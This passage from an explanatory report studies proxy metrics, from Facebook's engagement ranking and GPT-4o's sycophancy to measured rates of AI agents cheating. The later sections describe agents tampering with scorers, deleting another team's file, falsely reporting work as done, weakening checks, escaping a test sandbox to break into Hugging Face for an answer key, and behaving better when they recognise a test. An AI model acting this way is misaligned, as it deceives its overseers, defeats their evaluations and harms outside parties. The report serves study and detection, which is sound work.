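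In company tests that August, the change slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of daily users. Time on the platform declined, as Facebook had predicted. Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant ones. But in repeated surveys that summer, many users said the quality of their feeds had dropped. Those surveys were the closest Facebook had to a held-out measure, and the quality users reported fell while the score rose.

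Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, complained to Facebook that under the new ranking BuzzFeed's staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". A BuzzFeed list mocking things white people say had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race, while its articles on animals and self-care struggled. BuzzFeed had an interest in complaining, since its traffic had fallen 13 percent in the first half of the year.

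Political parties adapted too. According to an internal report from April 2019, one Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the share of its posts that were negative from 50 to 80 percent. Facebook's researchers also wrote that Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement. The parties said they tried to avoid them, but "you use what works".

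This is adversarial metric gaming, and its effects could carry over from one round to the next. When parties write more attacks, the feed has more of them to show every user, including those who never comment on one. But the leaked documents are weak evidence of the size of this effect and weaker evidence of its growth. The Polish figure is the party's own estimate, and even if it is exact, it covers only two points in time. The rise from 50 to 80 percent could have happened all at once when the party discovered what worked.

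Evidence from outside the company points the same way without settling the cause:

- Hagey and Horwitz cite research by the firm Constella Intelligence, which found that insults and threats on Spanish public pages about social and political debate rose by 43 percent in 15 months. The period began with the clashes over Catalan independence in late 2017, before the ranking changed, and those clashes are an obvious alternative explanation.
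- Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook's big algorithm change* describes data from the tracking company NewsWhip, in which divisive topics and angry reactions were prominent about 14 months after the announcement. Without a comparable platform that kept its old ranking, the data can't separate Facebook's decision from the news of that year.
- Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* reports on a 2022 study of local party pages. Shares of Republican posts may have doubled relative to Democratic ones by early 2019, even though Democrats posted more often. The researchers said the cause was difficult to establish.

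Facebook later repaired parts of the ranking. One component raised posts that people were likely to comment on or share further down a chain of reshares. In early tests, weakening it for civic and health topics reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend the change if it materially reduced the interaction score. In August 2021, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Its spokesman denied that a ranking change had caused the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades before Facebook existed.

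Facebook later reduced the visibility of news more broadly. Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025), in *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, studied 5.2 million posts by 40 news organizations and almost 8 billion user reactions. Showing less news reduces the reward for outrage, but it also demotes careful reporting. Visibility data don't measure tone, so it remains unclear whether the parties that became more negative in 2018 ever returned to their earlier tone.

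### What Twitter's users said they wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) describes an audit of Twitter designed to separate the effect of the ranking algorithm from that of users' own choices. Leaked documents can't separate them, since someone who follows angry accounts will see angry posts in any order. Twitter's algorithm predicted about ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, reposting or lingering on a tweet for two minutes. The researchers compared engagement, the proxy, with what users said they wanted to see.

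In February 2023 they collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 users: the first ten that the algorithm would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. Users then rated all of them in random order, without knowing which set each came from. The table gives the average difference between the algorithm's selection and the most recent tweets, in standard deviations (SD):

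| What users reported | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see tweets like this one, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see tweets like this one, political tweets only | −0.18 |

The last two rows matter most for judging engagement as a proxy for what users wanted. Users liked the algorithm's choices slightly better overall, so engagement was somewhat useful as a guide, but it was a bad guide for political tweets. An average across the whole feed would have hidden this, because political tweets are only part of it.

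Ranking tweets by users' stated preferences instead of engagement reduced the distortion but did not remove it. Milli and colleagues took the roughly 20 tweets each user had rated and simulated a feed of the ten that user valued most. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's selection, mostly because it dropped tweets by the other side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. The share of political tweets attacking the other side stayed about the same. People may sincerely want to see their opponents insulted, in which case satisfying users and reducing hostility are different goals. In a further simulation, choosing the less hostile tweet when a user valued two equally greatly reduced these attacks. Neither simulation shows how a full feed would look, because each had only about 20 tweets per user to choose from, and about half of those had been selected for engagement.

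The audit covers one moment, and Milli and colleagues say they did not measure feedback over time. They also say their estimates could be too low, because writers may already have learned to produce what the algorithm favors and users may have followed accounts it recommended. Both would make the chronological feed more like the algorithmic one and shrink the measured difference. However, readers reported how they felt right after each tweet, and those feelings may have faded within the hour.

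### Three experiments that found no change in attitudes

During the 2020 US election, researchers tested whether removing engagement ranking from Facebook and Instagram would make people less hostile, as it might if the ranking were steadily making them more so. *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, describes the research, a partnership that Meta's own researchers initiated.

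Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, gave a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds in place of the usual ranking. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content on both. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends and sources with politically mixed audiences. Their polarization, political knowledge and other key attitudes did not change significantly over the three-month study.

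Two companion experiments changed Facebook's feed in other ways. One removed all reshared posts for a random subset of about 23,000 users. According to Princeton SPIA (2023), those in the subset saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. The other experiment reduced content from like-minded sources by about a third and also had no notable effect on attitudes, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*.

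These results are strong evidence against the idea that a few months of engagement ranking makes the average user more extreme. The studies were randomized, lasted through a bitter election, and substantially changed what people saw.

The 2020 experiments are weaker evidence about the loop described in Facebook's documents. Each experiment changed only some users' feeds. A Polish or American party would have had no reason to write gentler posts for that small share of readers, so participants' feeds still drew on posts written under the old incentives. Milli and colleagues raise the same objection. Facebook had also weakened part of its ranking for civic content a few months earlier, so the experiments tested a partly repaired system. To test the loop itself, a platform would have to change the ranking for a whole country or region and track for many months how people there wrote.

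### Two experiments on X that found one

Later experiments on X (formerly Twitter), which researchers ran without the company's help, did find effects. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) targeted a particular kind of post instead of the whole algorithm in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. *Science* published the work in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

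Participants installed a browser extension that rearranged their feeds as they loaded. A language model scored each political post on eight signs of partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence. Posts counted as hostile if they showed at least four of the eight signs, and these made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw. After three days without changes, the extension moved hostile posts down for one group and added more of them for another, while control groups kept their usual feeds. The changes lasted a week in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 people finished the study.

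Participants rated their feelings toward the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Both confidence intervals came close to including zero. Piccardi and colleagues equate the size of each change to about three years of the national trend in polarization, but a difference measured the day after a one-week study may not last as long as a trend that took years to build. Anger and sadness also changed while people were using the feed, but those changes were no longer significant in the survey afterwards.

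The two groups' feelings changed by about the same amount, even though exposure to hostile posts fell by 91 percent in the first group and rose by only 23 percent in the second. The added posts may have stood out more because they matched the participants' own politics. The estimates are also imprecise enough that chance could explain the similarity.

Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on engagement and concluded that any effect was probably small. If so, a platform could reduce hostility with little loss of engagement. However, the data don't rule out a substantial loss. The resharing rate was 0.46 percent in the group that saw fewer hostile posts and 0.74 percent in its control group. A true drop of that size would matter a great deal to a company that ranks by engagement.

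The other experiment compared the effects of turning an algorithm on and off. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 active US users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Before the study, 76 percent had used the algorithmic feed and 24 percent the chronological one, so some people switched in each direction and others stayed on the same feed.

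Users who switched to the algorithm became more engaged, and their views on policy and current events became 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. For example, 25 percent of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off did not move users' views back. Neither switch affected partisanship or feelings toward the other party.

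Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people followed. Among users who switched the algorithm on, 11.7 percent followed a conservative account afterwards, compared with 8.0 percent of those who did not. Users who switched it off kept following the same accounts. In a smaller sample, people newly exposed to the algorithm also had 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds, which were supposed to be free of its influence. Milli and colleagues suspected the same contamination in their baseline.

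| Change to the feed | Length | Effect on political attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram: algorithm off (Guess and colleagues) | 3 months | None detected |
| Facebook: no reshared posts | 3 months | None detected |
| Facebook: a third less like-minded content | 3 months | None detected |
| X: hostile posts moved down or added (Piccardi and colleagues) | 1 week | About 2 degrees warmer or colder toward the other party |
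| X: algorithm on (Gauthier and colleagues) | 7 weeks | 0.12 SD more conservative, no change in polarization |
| X: algorithm off (Gauthier and colleagues) | 7 weeks | None detected |

The results conflict less than they appear to. Turning off the algorithm had no detectable effect on attitudes on any of the three platforms. But switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of their effects could cancel out, whereas Piccardi and colleagues changed only the ranking of hostile posts. The platforms, years and questions also differed. The 2020 studies can therefore be right that switching off an algorithm changes little within three months, but still be a misleading guide to what the algorithm did when people first encountered it.

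Switching the algorithm off brings s in the recurrence close to zero. Users' views did not drift back over the next seven weeks, which fits a carry-over factor near 1, with the effect persisting through the accounts they followed. Alternatively, people who had chosen the chronological feed may have been easier to influence, and the algorithm may never have changed the others' views. The asymmetry remained after Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other known differences, but they acknowledge that unmeasured traits could explain it. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by switching the algorithm on for a random group, then off again, and measuring whether their views returned to where they started.

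A change can also last without growing. The researchers surveyed attitudes before and after the experiment, so they can't tell whether the seventh week changed them more than the first. Advertising experiments have followed users for much longer than any of these feed studies did.

It is also unclear how much of the political shift came from optimizing engagement. Posts selected by X's algorithm averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. The algorithm also showed 58 percent fewer posts from news organizations and somewhat more from political activists. But the experiment tested the algorithm as a whole, including any choices the company made for other reasons. The conservative shift is a second-order effect whether or not one welcomes it, because a company that wants more engagement doesn't need it.

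### The flattering update to GPT-4o

Users' approval can shape a chatbot more directly than it shapes a feed, because developers can train the chatbot on that approval. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's own account of the failure.

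The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. This used people's immediate approval as a proxy for the true goal of helping them. The two usually match, since a thumbs-down often means something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them to one that corrects them. OpenAI believes that the new reward, along with changes to the model's memory and the freshness of its data, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when the company examined it separately.

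OpenAI had four kinds of checks before release, and they failed in different ways:

| Check | What happened |
|---|---|
| Automatic tests of ability and behavior | Results generally looked good, but no test for release tracked sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new model |
| Safety tests | They dealt mainly with severe risks and malicious users |
| Conversations with expert testers | Some felt that the model's behavior was slightly off |

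OpenAI's user trial of the update deserved more suspicion than it got. Its results included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that the update had trained the model to raise, so the trial was not a held-out measure and a flattering model would be expected to do well on it. The expert testers were the most independent check on the model's manner, but they had only an impression to weigh against favorable numbers. OpenAI released the update anyway and later called this "the wrong call".

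By Sunday, April 27, the company could see from early use that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behavior problems block a release even when user trials look good.

OpenAI is unusually frank in this account about what it missed, but the account is less informative about causes. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no figures for how much more flattering the model became or how much the thumbs-up reward contributed. Training otherwise identical models with and without that reward would show how much it contributed.

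The episode also doesn't show whether sycophancy grows from one release to the next. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said the company had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Users could grow used to agreement, reward it more often and so train the next version to agree even more, but OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic version within days, before any such loop could appear. To look for one, researchers would need to put the same questions to each successive release and score the flattery with a method that was not used to train any of them.

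## How often current AI agents game their measures

In 2026, several groups published rates of misbehavior for agents that carry out tasks, ranging from under 1 percent to over 60 percent. Some rates come from tests, some from logs of real work and some from users' complaints. The groups also studied different models, counted different behaviors and divided by different totals. Most groups count "cheating", which is slightly broader than metric gaming because it can include breaking a rule without any gain in score. OpenAI published no figures for how often the withdrawn version of GPT-4o flattered people.

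### Tests that offer a shortcut

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company launched in December 2026, compares 20 models on one reward-hacking test. Each model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). An agent cheats if it tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that undermines it, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one run, an agent had to free up space in a file store shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report it.

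| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0–19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four models that anyone can download | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so the exact order near the top means little, but the gap between the top and the bottom is too large to be explained by chance.

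The result is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the others would score 4 percent, the same as a model that cheated in 4 percent of runs in every scenario. A company choosing an agent would want to know which of these it was getting, and Gray Swan publishes the results for each environment. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

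METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had gamed about 30 percent of its runs on a set of AI research tasks. The drop to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8 percent 18 months later may partly reflect the different tests, since o3's own results varied widely from one test to another. NIST, the US standards agency, searched its logs of a cybersecurity benchmark called Cybench for tasks that a model had solved by finding the answer online. It found one case for o3, three for GPT-5 and none for any other model. But *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs* found that o3 gamed its scenarios far more than the other models tested, often after being told not to. Small changes to the prompt also changed the models' behavior considerably, which makes any single rate hard to interpret.

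NIST describes work at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic that modified common benchmarks so that models could succeed only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in a majority of cases. These tests give a very clear count of cheating, but only for situations where a model has no legitimate way to succeed.

### Cheating on tests of ability

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in tests it had built to measure how well models can hack. The model has to find a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer system, and it may attack only certain targets. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts a run as cheating if the model went beyond those targets or broke an explicit rule. Nobody prompted the models to cheat. A separate language model read the full record of each run and labeled it. It misses some cases, so AISI treats the resulting rates as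 lower bounds.

*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models cheated, at rates from 7.8 to 14.1 percent, or 37 to 67 of each model's 475 runs. These rates don't show how much cheating inflated the ability scores AISI publishes, because they count attempts and AISI's staff also read transcripts to keep successful cheats out of those scores. When asked about their conduct afterwards, the models did not reliably admit the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

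The most alarming case began with a setup error that made one task impossible. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI says it could have worked against less secure systems.

Dreadnode, a security company, found more cheating on the same general kind of task. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) had 22 models each attempt 23 tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs individually. Under the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5 percent of the tasks but solved only 26.1 percent without cheating, so the pass rate overstated their ability by about 15 percentage points. Cheating accounted for 37 percent of passes, or 15 percent of all attempts.

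Kouremetis contrasts the result with NIST's earlier audit, which found cheating in only 0.3 percent of Cybench logs. Newer models probably explain part of the difference, but different definitions of cheating must also contribute, since NIST counted answers found online and Kouremetis also counts answers taken from the testing system itself.

The strictest instructions, which listed the prohibited behaviors and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced the tendency to cheat from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. But eight models still produced passes by cheating, and four cheated more than before. The remaining cheating shifted from searching the web toward probing the testing system, the same kind of behavior that set off AISI's alert. A ban that removes three-quarters of the cases may leave the more dangerous ones, so a falling count can mislead unless someone also examines what kinds of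 cheating are left.

The evidence conflicts on whether more capable models cheat more. More capable models generally cheated at higher rates on the impossible benchmarks that NIST describes, and the same pattern appeared among coding agents under pressure to raise a public score. AISI found no clear trend and concludes that training methods matter as well as ability. Gray Swan's results support AISI on this point, since some of the strongest models available have the lowest rates. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for MIRI, Rogero (2026) claims that more capable models game their measures in more sophisticated ways. That claim is compatible with both sides, and if it is right, each case could do more harm even if the rate stayed flat.

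### Logs of real coding work

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the AI research organization Transluce, examined logs of about 8,600 sessions in which people used coding agents for real work. Some sessions came from a public collection called SWE-chat, and the rest came from Transluce's own use of coding agents.

Zhang's team had a language model check each session for overselling and monitor evasion. Overselling means making false or misleading statements about the work, such as declaring an unfinished task done. In one session, an agent updating a set of tests deleted one it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests. Monitor evasion means weakening checks or reviews without the user's permission. Either behavior counted as severe if it was blatant and persistent, if the transcript contained evidence of malicious intent,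 or if it had serious consequences, such as sending unreviewed code into a live product.

| Severe cases | Public sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |
| Overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

Transluce's headline figure of around 2 percent for each behavior covers only the public sessions. Across both collections, the rate is about 1.1 percent. The large difference between the two collections could come from the models, the tasks or how closely people supervised the agents. Zhang warns against comparing models on these data because each model was used in a different, non-random set of sessions.

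Logs have a great advantage over evaluations because they record real work, so the agent's behavior can't be a performance for an evaluator. But logs usually lack a held-out measure. If an agent writes code that passes the tests but doesn't do what the user wanted, and neither of them mentions it, the transcript may look like a success.

The two behaviors also only partly match metric gaming. Overselling counts as gaming if the measure is the user's impression that the job is finished, but an agent that skips a review to save time may not be raising any score. The 2 percent figure is probably low for these behaviors in the public sessions, because Zhang's team took particular care to avoid false alarms among the severe cases and the table leaves out milder ones.

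### Complaints from users

*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from the project Reward Hacking in the Wild, presents 3,607 reports of agents misbehaving, gathered from public posts on sites such as GitHub and Hacker News. Nobody has verified the reports, and a language model labeled them. It labeled 217 reports (6.0 percent) "reward hacking", 87 "metric spoofing" and 45 "test tampering". A report can have several labels, so these three cover at most 349 reports, or just under 10 percent. Overeagerness (43 percent) and destructive actions (17 percent) are more common. About four-fifths of the reports describe negligible or minor harm, and 121 describe severe harm.

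None of these percentages is a rate of gaming, because nobody knows how many sessions produced no complaint. The 6 percent is also a poor guide to gaming's share of all misbehavior, because people post about what they notice. They notice a deleted database at once, but code that passes its tests for the wrong reason can go undetected for months, and its owner may never connect the eventual fault with the agent. Gaming that works is therefore almost necessarily missing from the collection. The number of reports will also rise as more people use agents, even if the agents behave no worse.

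Reports are more useful for learning what kinds of harm occur, including kinds that no tester had thought to look for.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, in an environment that should have had no internet connection. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and many of the benchmarks used to test them. SecurityBuzz's *AI Models Keep Breaking Their Own Rules*, which draws on OpenAI's disclosure, says they did it to retrieve the benchmark's answer key. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation had sent one another more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to fool the program that scored them. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI acknowledged its part five days later.

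Digital Trends' *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI were caught breaking the rules again* reports that OpenAI's models hacked into four other organizations. Anthropic reviewed its own tests in response to the news and found that Claude had gained unauthorized access to three companies.

Gaming here harmed companies that had no part in the test, whereas in most of the experiments described so far it misled only the people who had set the measure. OpenAI could throw out the scores and rerun the benchmark, but that would not undo the harm to Hugging Face, just as an honest recount of solved crimes would not have changed the burglars' sentences.

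The episode is hard to turn into a frequency because one could count it as one incident, five victims or 1,200 agents. The record is also incomplete. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), outside investigators had six days to review more than 70,000 messages and files and 1,300 transcripts. They concentrated on July 7 to 13, although OpenAI has said its teams saw signs of agents breaking out of test environments as early as May.

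### From a test to ordinary work

Nobody can read the rate for everyday work off Gray Swan's table. An agent games a task only if the task offers a shortcut and the agent takes it:

rate in ordinary work = share of tasks with a shortcut × chance of taking it

Gray Swan describes its tasks as ordinary, but nearly all of them probably offer a way to cheat, since a test can't record cheating otherwise. If 5 percent of the tasks in a company's daily work offered one, an agent that takes 62.8 percent of shortcuts would game 3.1 percent of its tasks, and one that takes 4.1 percent would game 0.2 percent. The 5 percent is invented, and the real share surely varies a great deal between, say, work checked by automatic tests and work that a colleague reads line by line.

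The second factor can also change in either direction. Real tasks may be longer and harder than tests, and real users may keep demanding better results. In the experiments with single agents, the agents cheated earlier when demands were insistent. But real users may also write clearer rules than the testers did, or block the shortcut. NIST reports that when the company Scale AI cut off models' access to Hugging Face, where many benchmark answers were available, the models' performance fell by about 15 percent.

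A test that tempts models to cheat may not even rank them correctly when their rates are close. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tie at 4.1 percent in Gray Swan's test. On another benchmark, still in development, a researcher who posts on the forum LessWrong as peralice found that Fable 5.2 cheated in roughly 10 percent of runs and Opus 5.5 in roughly 30 percent. The difference between 4 and 63 percent is much more likely to hold on a different test than the difference between two models at the top.

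### What a low rate adds up to

People give agents many tasks, so even a small rate matters. If an agent games each task with probability p, and the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one case in n tasks is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For 100 tasks this gives:

| Rate per task | Average number of cases | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (severe overselling, Transluce's own sessions) | 0.1 | 10% |
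| 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra, Gray Swan's test) | 0.8 | 55% |
| 1.8% (severe overselling, public sessions) | 1.8 | 84% |
| 4.1% (Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, Gray Swan's test) | 4.1 | 98% |

The two Gray Swan rows apply to 100 tasks that are as tempting as Gray Swan's scenarios. Across the confidence interval for Opus 5.5, the chance of at least one case ranges from 70 percent to over 99.9 percent.

Independence between tasks is a strong assumption. Suppose the entire 4.1 percent came from one kind of task, on which the agent always cheats. A company that gives it 100 tasks of a single kind, picked at random, would then have about a 96 percent chance of seeing no cheating and a 4 percent chance of seeing it 100 times. The average is still 4.1 cases, but a bank that runs the same check on every loan would risk having the agent cheat on all of them, rather than on a scattered few.

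In the table, gamed tasks accumulate but don't compound, because the hundredth task is no more likely to be gamed than the first. Compounding would require one gamed task to make gaming more likely in the next, as when agents copied an accepted cheat from a shared record. The rates in this section can't show whether this happens, because each treats its runs or sessions as separate events. Someone with a company's logs could check by comparing the rate of gaming in sessions that follow a gamed session in the same project with the rate in all other sessions. The comparison would need to account for gaming being more tempting in some projects from the start.

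### Lower rates and models that recognize a test

On Gray Swan's test, newer models often cheat less than older ones from the same company. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 percent of runs and Opus 5.5 in 4.1 percent. All the Gemini 4 models cheated far less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash, though that comparison mixes different classes of model. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, which makes it unlikely that the newer models had learned the answers. A model could still notice that a situation looks like a test.

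A small experiment from November 2026 suggests that this matters. peralice (2026), *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, used a honeypot, an environment with an obvious shortcut left as bait. In some runs, the prompt began with one extra line: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour."

| Model | Took the shortcut without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
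| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

If Fable 5.2 sometimes recognizes a test without help, then even 34 percent underestimates how often it takes the shortcut when it thinks the work is real. If it recognized the honeypot in half of the runs without the line, and took the shortcut in 7 percent of that half, it would have had to take it in 61 percent of the other half to average 34 percent. That would make it no more honest than its predecessor. Nobody knows in what share of those runs it recognized the test, and the share could be close to zero.

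The result comes from one environment and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. The post's original title called Fable 5.2 "very, very paranoid", but peralice withdrew that description after a reader's comment. A more innocent explanation is that a model might take a line about measuring behavior as a hint that behavior matters, and so as a request to work properly. Plain reminders have reduced cheating in other experiments. A control line that asked for honest work without mentioning a test would help to separate the two explanations.

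Other observations in the post also suggest recognition, or at least count against a general improvement in honesty. Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated on most of the honeypots in the unfinished benchmark, but it did cheat on a task from an established benchmark with accidental flaws, where peralice had raised the target score. Peralice's impression is that it exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5. Some of its cheating was also hard to detect. Peralice first thought the grader had flagged several runs by mistake, because the model's account of its solution sounded honest, but then found that the numbers in the account differed from those in the code.

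Anthropic's audits also show models responding to the signs of a test. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes figures from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's report on its safety tests. In 43 percent of audit transcripts, Anthropic found evidence in the model's internal activity that it took the situation for a test and let that shape a substantive choice, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 32 percent for Opus 5. These are not rates of deception, since a model that notices a test could also have other reasons to choose well. Cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how much, or in what direction, this awareness changed the model's behavior.

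Reward-seeking grew during o3's training, and it could explain why a model would behave this way, since a reward-seeking model would cheat less wherever it expected a grader to penalize cheating. Public rankings may add to the pressure. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter hopes the tracker will get companies to compete on safety as well as ability. If they do, the cheating rate becomes a target too. A developer can lower it by training models to cheat less or, unintentionally, by training models that are better at spotting honeypots.

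Running every scenario with and without a line about testing would catch a model like Fable 5.2, whose gaming rates differ widely between the two versions. It would miss a model that recognizes the scenarios as tests without that line, because both of its rates would be low. To catch that kind of model, testers need tasks it can't tell from real work, perhaps rebuilt from logs like Transluce's, with a held-out measure added.

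## Methods for detecting drift, and how well they work

A held-out measure shows the size of the proxy gap at one point in time. Detecting drift requires a series of measurements, and in the early rounds the drift is often smaller than the noise. Collecting more cases helps, but some of the best methods instead combine weak evidence from many rounds or compare groups that differ only in their history.

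### Tests the agent never sees

The simplest way to get a held-out measure is to hide some of the tests from the agent. In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems and hid 30 percent of each problem's tests, up to ten. They treated any solution that passed every visible test but failed a hidden one as suspected gaming. A program also flagged changes to the test files, and language models judged each final solution. People then reviewed the flagged cases.

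Three agents (Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI) each attempted the 145 problems that had clear specifications. The hidden tests flagged nine of the 435 runs. Two of the nine were gaming, three were crude shortcuts that the researchers classed separately, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. The reviewers found five cases of gaming, so the hidden tests missed three. In two of those, the agent also failed visible tests, so the gaming had not earned it a pass. In the third, the agent altered the test files, but its solution passed the hidden tests.

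Three of Claude Code's shortcuts also passed every test, visible and hidden. Both sets of tests came from the same badly chosen pool, so they missed the same things. Hidden tests work better when they check a different kind of thing from the visible tests, as SpecBench's tests of combined features do.

Gabor and colleagues found the AI judge highly effective in clear cases and say that hidden tests added little. This is good evidence that a judge works for short programs, which it can read in full. But people only spot-checked the solutions that no method had flagged, so gaming that fooled every method would have counted as honest work. A judge's verdict also doesn't show how far the score overstates the result, which someone tracking the proxy gap needs to know.

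The size of the gap between an agent's measured score and its score on hidden tests doesn't show what caused it. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) illustrates this with three scripted runs of a task to match orders to delivery records. All three scored 100 percent but got only half of the orders right. One run contained honest mistakes, while the other two manipulated the score. To separate them, Kezendirane undid the manipulation in the final records and recalculated the score. The honest run stayed at 100 percent and the others fell to 50. This method requires a complete log and a list of manipulations to undo.

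### Shortcuts planted on purpose

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* builds the detector into the task. It wraps text games in a simulated file system and plants shortcuts there, such as a file containing the answer. Every action passes through the wrapper, which automatically records whether the agent used a shortcut, so no person or model has to interpret the run.

Twelve models played 21 games in sequences of three. Averaged over four kinds of shortcut, the models used a given kind in 17 percent of sequences, ranging from 8.5 percent for GPT-5.4 to 28.5 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast. A model's rate for one kind poorly predicted its rate for another. For example, GLM-5.1 read its opponent's private instructions in 60 percent of sequences but tampered with them in only 6 percent.

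In a separate experiment, three models played ten games of Wordle in a row and could remember earlier games. They often needed several games to find the answer file, but a model that had used it once almost always used it again. The paper calls this behavior "addictive", though a simpler explanation is that the model now knew where the file was. The sequences with an earlier cheat also came disproportionately from models inclined to cheat. Erasing the memory of the first cheat in a random half of the sequences would show how much of the repetition depends on that memory.

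The wrapper catches every use of a planted shortcut, but it detects nothing else the agent might exploit. It can also be too strict, since it counts opening the answer file as cheating even if the agent ignores the contents. A model that recognizes the shortcut as a test may also behave better than it would in real use.

### Comparison groups that run for months

Some drift happens in users rather than in the agent. When Google shows more ads beside its search results, clicks may rise at first, but users who keep seeing poor ads learn to ignore them. A short experiment measures the extra clicks but ends before most of this learning happens.

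Running the experiment for longer is not enough to isolate the learned response, because the immediate effect of extra ads varies with the season and with other changes to the system, and these variations can be larger than the learned response. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, found it basically impossible to remove these variations by statistical adjustment, so they changed the experiment's design in two ways.

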